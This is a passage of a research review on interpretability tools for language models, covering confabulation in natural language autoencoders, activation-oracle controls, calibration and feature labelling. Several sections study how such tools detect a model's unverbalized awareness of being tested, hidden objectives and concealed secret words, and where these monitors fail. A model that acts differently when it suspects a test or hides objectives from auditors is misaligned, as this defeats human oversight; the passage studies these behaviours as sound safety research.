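Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false claims by running their Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that someone could check against the text, then judged whether each was true and how specific it was. Haiku was generally reliable but misclassified some claims.

Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about specific details. For one passage, the thematic claim was that the text concerned Joseon historical records, while more specific claims included the name of a historical figure or an alleged quotation. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the passage did not name.

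This is what we would expect if the decoder combines its prior with evidence from the activation. The activation is strong evidence for Korean history over other subjects, so the decoder gets the theme right. It provides little or no evidence for one source over another, so the decoder supplies a famous one. A reader can learn the subject from the decoder's claim, but would be wrong to report that the model was representing that particular source.

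Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim in the final token's explanation appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers trust an explanation's themes more than its details, and they give a detail more weight if it appears at several positions.

Recurrence is a useful sign that a claim is true, but ten explanations are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same decoder reads all of them, so it can repeat the same wrong guess. Broad claims are also more likely both to be true and to recur, which could explain part of the link between recurrence and truth. The check also takes a fair amount of compute, because the NLA generates around 500 tokens for each activation.

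In a third experiment, the researchers used the reconstructor to test claims by deleting them one at a time from an explanation and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The effects were noisy on individual texts, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim.

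Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. The deletion result suggests that the rate should have gradually fallen, since true claims contribute more to the reward than false ones.

All of these measurements concern the input text. A reader can't use the transcript to verify a claim that the target model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested. The researchers checked some of these claims by other means, including steering, but did not measure how often such claims are false.

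### How a false claim can help the reconstructor

The reconstructor learns from the decoder's own explanations, so it learns which activations usually accompany a word, whatever the word means to us. The argument about amoxicillin assumed instead that the reconstructor uses the word's ordinary meaning. Suppose the decoder mentions amoxicillin whenever an activation encodes a short course of medicine. The reconstructor will learn to associate the word with a short course. For a text about ten days of ibuprofen, the mention of amoxicillin will be false, but deleting it will still make the reconstruction worse.

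In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner gave some NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a warm start on entirely implausible statements. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of plausible statements only from 0.08% to 0.7%, yet these NLAs rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as NLAs with a normal warm start. In this model at least, the reward does very little to make the decoder replace implausible statements with plausible ones.

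Anthropic's own results contain a smaller hint of the same effect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations to remove claims that contradicted each other, the FVE fell substantially. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of the false ones were probably raising the FVE, although the rewriting may have removed true content as well.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. They distinguish words that identify an activation from words that explain what it does. Their example is an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words might be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If so, deleting the remark about softening bad news would not change the score. If the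 remark does affect the reconstructor's estimate, the reward depends on the resulting estimate, so a false remark that produced the same estimate would score equally well.

They read the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, whereas they argue that both kinds should do equally badly if the reconstruction score measured truth. We would expect this ordering if the score depends on how close a claim's wording brings the estimate to the activation, with true claims doing best because they are usually the closest.

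The objection doesn't show that claims about a model's reasoning are usually false. A decoder may well mention softening bad news mainly when the target model is doing so, in which case the words would be true and useful to the reconstructor. But the score would be just as high if the decoder consistently used those words for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their explanations need checking and recommend using them as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where an auditor most needs it, because if a commercial model has a hidden objective, there is no independent record of that objective to compare with the explanation. They recommend that researchers report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and label the explanatory ones as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention.

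### Telling activations apart, and telling claims apart

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the difference between identifying an activation and recognising a true account of it, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. For each conversation, Denamganaï gave the NLA's explanation of one activation to the reconstructor and measured the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. He then did the same with competing accounts. An account won a comparison if its rebuilt activation was closer to the real one.

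The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from eight other conversations, so the explanations contained plenty of information about which activation they described.

The other competitors each differed from the original explanation in a single claim. A language model that had not taken part in the NLA's training made the changes, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of the user's field, and a judge model confirmed that the meaning had changed. Against these competitors, the original won only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from chance.

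The angles explain why the reconstructor is so insensitive to a single claim. Its estimate was typically about 22° away from the real activation. Changing one token in the explanation moved the estimate by only 1.6°, and the movement was almost perpendicular to the existing error. If it were exactly perpendicular, the new error $e$ would satisfy

$$\cos e = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives $e \approx 22.06^\circ$, an increase of 0.06°. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for accounts with one changed claim. By comparison, substituting an account of a different conversation raised the error by almost 24°. Even a light paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by 1.78°, so the reconstructor penalised a change of wording far more than a change from "trademark" to "copyright".

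A high reconstruction score applies to the explanation as a whole. A hundred or so words can jointly identify an activation, and getting any one of them wrong may barely lower the score. During training, larger differences in reward between explanations easily obscure such a small one, so the decoder gets only a weak signal about whether a particular name is right.

The 60.2% figure needs caution because Denamganaï treats the NLA's explanation as true. When Lek and colleagues examined Anthropic's released NLA for the same target model, their judge rated 92.6% of its claims as unsupported by the source text. Many of the comparisons may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case we would expect a result near 50% even from a reconstructor that could distinguish true claims from false ones. The angles don't depend on the explanation being true. The test also uses only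 one NLA, and all the claims it changes are about the conversation rather than what the target model was doing with it.

### Does confabulation grow during training?

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with Anthropic's published method on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They report that confabulation increases as reconstruction improves, which appears to contradict the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

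Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Lek and colleagues' main evidence is a confabulation index that correlates strongly with FVE (0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus). The index averages the relative growth in the share of claims that the source text doesn't support and in the number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences. Writing defects at least roughly doubled, rising by about 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation to around 1.5. The share of unsupported claims, and the share of the text they take up, rose by at most 11 percentage points. Most of the growth in the index must therefore come from worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily.

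The remaining disagreement is over whether the rate of false claims stays roughly flat or rises modestly during training. Zhang and Turner's results support a rise. In their NLAs with a normal warm start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% over training. But they also used Qwen2.5-7B, while the flat rate comes from NLAs for Claude models, and larger models may behave differently. Among the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found the most unsupported claims in the smallest, at 92.6%, and the fewest in the two largest, at about 76%. However, those four come from three model families, and the figures describe finished NLAs, so they don't show how the rate changes during training.

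The texts also differed. Lek and colleagues measured confabulation on examples from classification datasets, at least some of which are only a sentence long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used text like that in a model's original training data. An explanation of a few snippets can easily contain more claims than one sentence could support, which would raise the level of unsupported claims. Short texts alone wouldn't explain why the level rises during training, since the test texts stayed the same. The warm starts also came from different models, one from Claude Opus 4.5 and the other from an open Qwen model. Anthropic has not released its evaluation code, so Lek and colleagues could not repeat its measurement exactly.

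Reconstruction training probably makes confabulation somewhat worse in small models, while its effect in larger ones is unclear. In either case, much of the confabulation is present before reinforcement learning begins. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLAs, 79% of statements were implausible at the start. In Lek and colleagues' reruns, the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 points, which implies that well over half were already unsupported after the warm start.

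Training did make the explanations more useful over the same period. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts and a question that the two texts answer differently. For example, one text might have Alice lending Bob a book and the other have Bob lending it to Alice, with the question being who lent the book. A judge model chose between two answers using only the explanation. Without an explanation, it was at chance (50%). With explanations produced after the warm start, the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 60–67%, depending on the target model, and this rose to about 68–82% later in training (these are geometric averages, converted from the reported log-probabilities). An NLA can therefore become more informative while most of its individual claims remain unsupported.

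### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction reward itself is partly responsible, because it gives no credit for some kinds of true information. An explanation is usually compatible with many activations. If $\mu$ is the average of those activations, and both the activation $H$ and the estimate $u$ have length 1, then the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve is

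$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\,\|H-u\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

An explanation lowers the reconstruction error only if it changes the average of the activations that remain possible. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. With no explanation, their average is zero and the error is 2. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down eliminates half of the possibilities, but the average of right and left is also zero, so the error is still 2.

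Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a different task. It adds random noise to the activation and asks the reconstructor to work out what was added, given the explanation. The noisy activation is

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $a$ and $b$ set its relative strength. In the example, suppose the activation points right, and noise has moved it to a position about equally close to right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate is somewhere in between. With the explanation, the reconstructor can exclude up, and its estimate moves towards the correct answer. The same explanation that was worthless under the old reward now reduces the error.

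The decoder's reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x,\lambda,z)\|_2^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ ranges from values that give almost pure noise to values that give an almost clean activation. Most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between, because at the noisy extreme the task is again to estimate the average, and at the clean extreme the activation is visible without any explanation. $R$ is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the activation given the explanation, up to a term that is the same for every explanation of that activation.

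The table gives the share of claims that the source text did not support, as measured by Lek and colleagues' judge.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun with the original reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | no release tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations also had fewer writing defects and remained about as useful. A judge that saw only the explanation could classify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, with an accuracy within about one point of the original method's. Scores for predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification rose by about two points for Gemma but fell by two for Qwen and four for Apertus.

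This is a real improvement, but even in the best case three in five claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in unsupported claims that the original reward causes, keeping them near or below their level after the warm start. The richer reward may not be the reason for the improvement. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor instead of the current version, and Lek and colleagues mention other differences between the runs that limit any conclusion about cause.

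If the new reward is responsible, one possible reason is that it credits broad true statements that narrow down the possibilities without moving the average. Under the old reward, a decoder may have needed a vivid false detail to move the estimate in the right direction. Lek and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also point out that their reward can still favour unsupported wording, because it does not check claims against the text.

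### Penalising false claims directly

A more direct remedy is to make that comparison during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports taking three NLAs already trained for 500 iterations and training them for another 50 with an added reward from a language model judge, which rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Sensitivity to steering decreased, and the other evaluations showed no meaningful decline. If the lower sensitivity means that the explanations now respond less to changes in the activation, that is a significant drawback, because this responsiveness is part of what makes an explanation evidence about the activation.

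The researchers first applied the judge throughout training, but the explanations became vague and full of hedges. A simple version of the reward, in which a true claim earns one point and a false claim loses one, shows why. A claim with probability $p$ of being true earns $2p-1$ on average, so including it raises the reward only if $p$ is above one half. This removes the badly supported name of a king but keeps the dynasty. However, the safest claims always earn the most on average, so a decoder trained on this reward for long enough will produce statements such as "a formal historical text" instead of anything a researcher could use. Stopping after 50 iterations limits this effect, but the reward still favors the safest claims.

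Lek and colleagues raise a different concern, that supervision from the source text would bias explanations away from information found only in the activation. The judge can check whether a text mentions a king, but not whether the target model suspects it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld propose using an NLA's error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims about the model's processing. But an NLA trained against a judge may have improved only on the checkable claims, and its error rate on them would then be a much weaker guide to its error rate on the others.

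## Which controls show that a decoder's answer came from the activation?

Researchers can check whether a decoder's answer depends on the activation, though they usually can't check whether the answer is true. The controls that take the least work need only a few more runs of the decoder, while those that take the most involve changing the target model's internal state or training a second tool to read it.

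### Replacing the activation

The simplest control replaces the activation with a different vector and keeps the question, the layer number and the number of placeholders the same. If the oracle from the clinic example still answers "an antibiotic", its answer came from the question and its training. The substitute can be a zero vector, a random vector or an activation from another text, and the choice affects what the control shows.

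A zero vector doesn't work as a control with the injection method of Karvonen and colleagues, because the method divides the activation by its length before adding it, and a zero vector's length is zero. The researcher can skip the addition, but then the oracle reads a question mark with no activation added to it. Its training examples came with activations, so its answer may differ from the one it would give for a real but uninformative activation. The method can rescale a random vector, but such a vector is also unlike anything in the oracle's training.

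With such artificial substitutes, an unchanged answer shows that the answer didn't depend on the activation, but a changed answer may only mean that the strange input disrupted the decoder. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers inserted activations from one language model into another. When they inserted random vectors of the right length instead, accuracy fell to zero. If a decoder failed in the same way, a researcher could mistake the failure for evidence that its original answer had come from the activation.

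An activation from another text avoids this problem because it is an ordinary input. Ideally, the two texts differ only in what the question asks about. An activation from a sentence about a garden fence would show whether the oracle picked up the medical topic, but one from "a ten-day course of ibuprofen" would better test whether it picked up the drug. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers shuffled activations among test samples with the same prompt length, but 13 of the 396 samples had no partner and got their own activations back, so they repeated the test on the other 383.

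Keeping the text the same and changing the model is an even better control. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models. They fine-tuned three versions of each model, each to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, and gave all three the same prompts. At positions where the text was identical, the explanations named the model's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8%. The NLA's own prompt was also the same each time, so neither its training prior nor text inversion can explain the difference.

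These rates give a rough estimate of the evidence term in Bayes' rule. Even if we compare the lowest rate for the right word with the highest rate for a wrong one, an explanation is about four times as likely to mention "moon" when the secret is "moon" as when it is another word. An auditor who began with even odds between "moon" and one other word would then be about 80% confident in "moon". A single explanation that doesn't mention "moon" is much weaker evidence against it, since at least three in four explanations omitted the right word.

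A swap can show that an answer as a whole depends on the activation, but an explanation may still contain claims that don't. Auditors can also rarely run a control this clean, because they seldom have several versions of a model that differ only in the belief under investigation.

### Subtracting one activation from another

When an auditor has two versions of a model, the decoder can read the difference between their activations on the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions before the user's message as a safeguard. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the user's message cannot affect the activations at those positions, and any difference between the two models there must come from the fine-tuning. Decoding the differences revealed the secret word for most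 of the fine-tuned models tested, and the positions before the user's message were the most informative.

However, a difference between two activations is not a vector that either model produced, so an NLA's explanation of it could be misleading. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo", they took the activation for Paris, subtracted the one for France and added the one for Japan, then checked whether the NLA's explanation mentioned Tokyo, the target word. Across four models, the explanations named the target word 80–87% of the time when the researchers used the activations at the words themselves. The explanations almost never named the subtracted word. If the NLA had only detected which words were involved, it should have mentioned France about as often as Paris.

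The NLA could still have produced Tokyo from Japan by simple association. To check, the researchers decoded the third word's activation alone and set aside every analogy where this already produced the target. In the remaining cases, the combined vector still produced the target 77–82% of the time. Explanations that mentioned neither of the added words named the target 91–95% of the time. At later token positions, only the largest of the four models passed both checks, so auditors need to run such controls at the positions they plan to use.

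### Asking the question again

A researcher can also keep the activation unchanged and sample several answers to the same question. If the answers vary widely, the decoder is probably guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether the level of agreement can be used as the probability that the answer is correct. The study used 20 fine-tuned models with different secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, which gave 6,000 samples for each of four oracles.

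The comparison covered five measures of confidence. Two use the oracle's ordinary answer: the probability it assigned to the answer word, and the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. Two more come from asking the oracle how confident it is, and use either the number it gives from 0 to 100 or the probability it assigns to the label "very high". The last, forced choice, scores all 20 candidate words and picks the most probable.

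A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The errors were as follows, with agreement measured at the default sampling temperature of 1.0:

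| Measure of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 25.5% | 3.7% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Agreement of 20 answers | 5.7% | 17.7% | 14.7% | 13.4% |
| Number stated by the oracle | 58.2% | 78.3% | 75.3% | 56.2% |
| Probability of "very high" | 42.5% | 18.1% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Forced choice | 7.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 13.1% |

Agreement between samples did much better than the answer's probability on Qwen3-8B but much worse on Gemma-2-9B. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes the samples more varied, cut the Gemma-2-9B error to 5.4%. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

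A measure with low calibration error isn't necessarily useful, because a score that always equalled the oracle's overall accuracy would have no calibration error. A useful measure also gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the answer's probability ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one only 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. On Qwen3-8B, agreement and the answer's probability did about equally well on this test, at 83% and 84%. Agreement was better on that model only because its scores were closer to real probabilities.

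Asking an oracle for a numerical confidence score is useless as a control. The Gemma-2-9B oracle output "100" for nearly every answer, though only 22% were correct.

Forced choice raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In 32–48% of these cases, depending on the oracle, forced choice found the right word. The activation had affected the probabilities without determining the written answer, as in the Kenji Mori example. But forced choice requires a list of candidates, and it returns one of them even if the right answer isn't on the list.

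The Kenji Mori example also shows why a decoder that answers consistently may still be guessing. The activation lowered the odds for the wrong answer, "Japan", from 14:1 to 2.8:1. A decoder that sampled in proportion to these odds would answer "Japan" about 74% of the time with the activation and about 93% of the time without it, so its answers would agree more often when it had no activation to read.

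The secret-word test mostly avoids this problem because each of its 20 words is the correct answer equally often. The calibration it measures may therefore not hold for questions with an obvious answer. That calibration doesn't carry over well even to new secret words. On Qwen3-8B, a standard correction to the answer's probability cut the calibration error to about 2% when the fitting and test data used the same words, but only to about 13% when the test words were new.

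Rewording the question tests the effect of the prior that the question creates, which repeated sampling leaves fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered evaluation scores by about 10%. One question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?", while another suggested an answer by asking whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. An answer that changes with the wording has little support from the activation, but one that stays the same may still be a guess, since "What kind of drug?" and "Which medicine?" both presuppose a medicine.

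Repetition is therefore more useful when combined with replacement. If the oracle answers "an antibiotic" in 18 of 20 samples with the real activation and 17 of 20 with substitutes, the agreement comes almost entirely from the prior. If it gives that answer in only 2 of 20 samples with substitutes, most of the agreement comes from the activation.

### Separating reading from answering

An activation oracle reads the activation and answers the question in one step, so it is hard to tell where a wrong detail came from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models in a method called AVPO. The first model, the inverter, receives the activation and a fixed instruction, but not the question, and tries to reconstruct the source text. An ordinary language model then answers the question from the reconstruction alone. If the inverter wrote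 "He went home with a ten-day course of treatment" and the second model answered "an antibiotic", a reader could see from the reconstruction that the second model had guessed.

The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens from their last activation. It then writes eight attempts at each text. Each attempt is scored mostly on how well a language model can use it to answer questions about the text's gist and details, and partly on how closely its names and numbers match the source. Further training makes high-scoring attempts more probable relative to low-scoring ones. Training on the high-scoring attempts alone barely helped.

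This further training raised a small Qwen inverter's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B activations from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best one-step decoder. The same language model supplied the training scores, answered the test questions and judged the answers, so the inverter may have partly learned to suit that model.

In a separate test on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, the one-step decoders invented a patient's name 87–99% of the time, compared with 10% for AVPO. But AVPO gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided false names by giving none. The additional training can't explain AVPO's lower rate of invented names, because the rate was 6% before that training. Separating the two steps, or training on reconstruction instead of questions, is a more likely cause.

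The summaries also show why a baseline with no activation is useful. AVPO identified the patient's sex 70% of the time, but the answering model also scored 70% with no text. Before the additional training, the score had been 96%, so the training apparently removed information that the inverter could already recover. It also made the text more repetitive.

AVPO prevents the question from influencing what the inverter writes, but the inverter's training prior can still influence it. If the inverter writes a plausible but false name, the answering model may repeat it. AVPO is also designed to do text inversion, so it can't show that a decoder has found privileged information. Like the inversion baselines that Li and colleagues used, it is better suited to checking whether an oracle's answer could have come from the text.

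### Changing the target model's state

If researchers can change what a target model represents, they can predict how a decoder's description should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to test whether their NLA could detect Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. For each transcript, they decoded 50 random tokens from the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation mentioned a test. They then made three comparisons.

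In one comparison of evaluations with real use, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model had never written that it suspected a test. However, the evaluations and the real transcripts contained different text, and the model's beliefs may also have differed. Some explanations named the benchmark, so the NLA itself might have recovered enough of a question to identify the test.

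The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The share of flagged transcripts stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Again, the rewriting changed the text as well as the model's likely beliefs.

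For the third comparison, they kept the prompts the same and steered the model. They computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and its activations on a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded. On all six evaluations, adding it increased the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it reduced the share, even where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

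A difference in prompts can't explain this result, but the NLA may have just described the vector the researchers added, because they steered every layer, including the one it reads. If so, the experiment shows that the NLA can report this direction when it is present, but not that the direction was there without steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their measure is best for comparing conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% confident it is being tested, and counting a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentions a test is an arbitrary choice.

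An NLA also makes it possible to turn an edited description into an intervention. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. If $\Delta$ is the edited activation minus the original one, they changed the target model's activation $h$ at the end of the first line to

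$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding a direction, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Because the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, the steering might have made "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment avoided this problem because its edit didn't mention any particular number. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered with the resulting direction at a single token of the system prompt. The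 model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. However, the model's preference for even numbers was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

These experiments show that the edited directions affect what the model does. They are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were true, because the reconstructor can turn any edited text into a direction. A useful control would be to apply the same edit to a poem where the model had never planned to write "rabbit", since the "mouse" direction might make the model mention mice there too.

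### Comparing with a probe or another decoder

A linear probe has no world knowledge to guess from, so comparing its predictions with a decoder's answers is a good check. If the probe doesn't detect something the decoder reports, the decoder may have confabulated it. But a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the decoder is wrong.

In the opposite case, a probe can find something that the decoder fails to report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes an experiment with versions of Qwen3-8B that were each fine-tuned to have one of five secret words. The researchers trained some oracles on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned versions. Oracles did worst on the model they were trained on. When the models had been trained only on the word game and gave helpful hints, the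 oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

The failure was specific to the word. When a target model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". An oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

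One plausible explanation is that nearly every activation in the first oracle's training carried a trace of "leaf", whatever the correct answer was. The trace would then not have helped predict answers, so the oracle could have learned to ignore it. The experiment doesn't establish this, but it shows that the information reached the oracle. A probe on the oracle's own late-layer activations identified the secret word far more often than chance. When the researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning from the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word partly recovered.

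The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so checking whether samples agreed would not have exposed the problem. Target models trained to refuse requests for the secret word were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller for these models.

Probes also need controls. In the same study, probes on the target models' activations identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the prompt had nothing to do with that word. But activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word. A fair test would use models the probes had not been trained on.

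A second decoder can serve the same purpose if its errors are likely to differ from the first's. Two oracles with the same training recipe and underlying model share most of their priors, so they can easily make the same guess. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a decoder from another model family is a realistic alternative, since their small Qwen inverter read Llama activations slightly better than an inverter built from Llama.

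### Testing one claim

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a good way to test the claim "the model believes it is being tested" with an activation oracle. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then repeated the question with the two options reversed, because an oracle may favour the option it read last. They did this with activations from three depths of the target model. Depth can matter a great deal. In Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word test, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle scored 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through.

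Let $\ell_E$ and $\ell_D$ be the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment" as the next word, before it converts them into probabilities. The difference between them is the log-odds of the two answers. Averaging over both orders gives

$$s(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[(\ell_E-\ell_D)_{\text{evaluation first}} + (\ell_E-\ell_D)_{\text{deployment first}}\Bigr]$$

Suppose the difference is 0.6 when "evaluation" comes first and 2.6 when it comes last. The average is 1.6, so the oracle favours "evaluation" by about 5 to 1. The researcher then asks the same questions about activations from ordinary conversations and gets an average of 1.4, or about 4 to 1. The two averages differ by only 0.2, so the original activation raised the odds by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$, and the oracle would have favoured "evaluation" without it. If the ordinary conversations had averaged −0.9, the factor would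 have been $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, and the claim would be worth pursuing.

In that case, the next step is to rule out text inversion. The researcher writes an obviously artificial version of a scenario and a realistic one, and has the model continue each with the same passage, which mentions neither tests nor anything that differs between the versions. The oracle then receives activations only from that passage. If its scores still differ, the nearby text can't be the reason. But the activations could still carry information about the earlier context, and the oracle might have inferred from it that the scenario was a test when the target model had not. An NLA's explanations of the same tokens are a useful check, because no question prompts them to mention testing.

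Researchers can also compare the decoder with a probe. They can train the probe on one set of artificial and realistic scenarios and test it on scenarios with a different subject and format, so that it can't succeed by recognising the style of a particular benchmark. Asking the target model directly takes less work, but the question itself may introduce the idea of a test, and the answer may not be honest.

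To find out whether the model uses this information, the researcher has to intervene. One way is to weaken the signal by subtracting the probe's direction while the model responds, then compare the effect on its behaviour with that of subtracting a random direction of the same length. If the behaviour changes only with the probe's direction, that is reasonable evidence that the model was responding to signs of a test. If the behaviour doesn't change, the researcher should report only that the model's activations distinguish artificial scenarios from realistic ones.

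## How do top-activating examples lead to wrong feature labels?

A language model writes each feature label beforehand from a small set of passages, so we can't expose a wrong label by swapping in another activation, as we can with a decoder's guess. To find out why a label is wrong, we have to examine those passages, how the labelling model interpreted them, and sometimes the feature itself.

### The strongest passages are a biased sample

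Suppose, in an invented case, that a feature is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. Its twenty strongest passages all come from contracts, so the labelling model writes "contracts". But only 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens are in contracts, and the corpus contains 6,000 contract tokens altogether. If we treat the feature as a detector of contracts, its precision is the share of active tokens that are in contracts, and its recall is the share of contract tokens on which it is active:

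$$\text{precision} = \frac{3{,}000}{10{,}000} = 30\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3{,}000}{6{,}000} = 50\%$$

A researcher who reports a contract whenever the feature is active will be wrong seven times out of ten, which is a precision of 0.3. If they also assume there is no contract whenever the feature is inactive, they will miss half of the contract text, which is a recall of 0.5. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.375 here.

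The pipeline picked the twenty passages because they activated the feature most strongly, so their agreement is weak evidence about the other 9,980 tokens. The labelling model's inference may have been sensible if the passages were treated as a random sample of the feature's activity. The chance of drawing twenty contracts would then be $0.3^{20}$, or about 3 in 100 billion, and "contracts" would be a far better explanation than luck.

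This warning dates from work on individual neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. One neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs mean, while its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates. Across four corpora, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, and a researcher using only one corpus would have seen only one of them.

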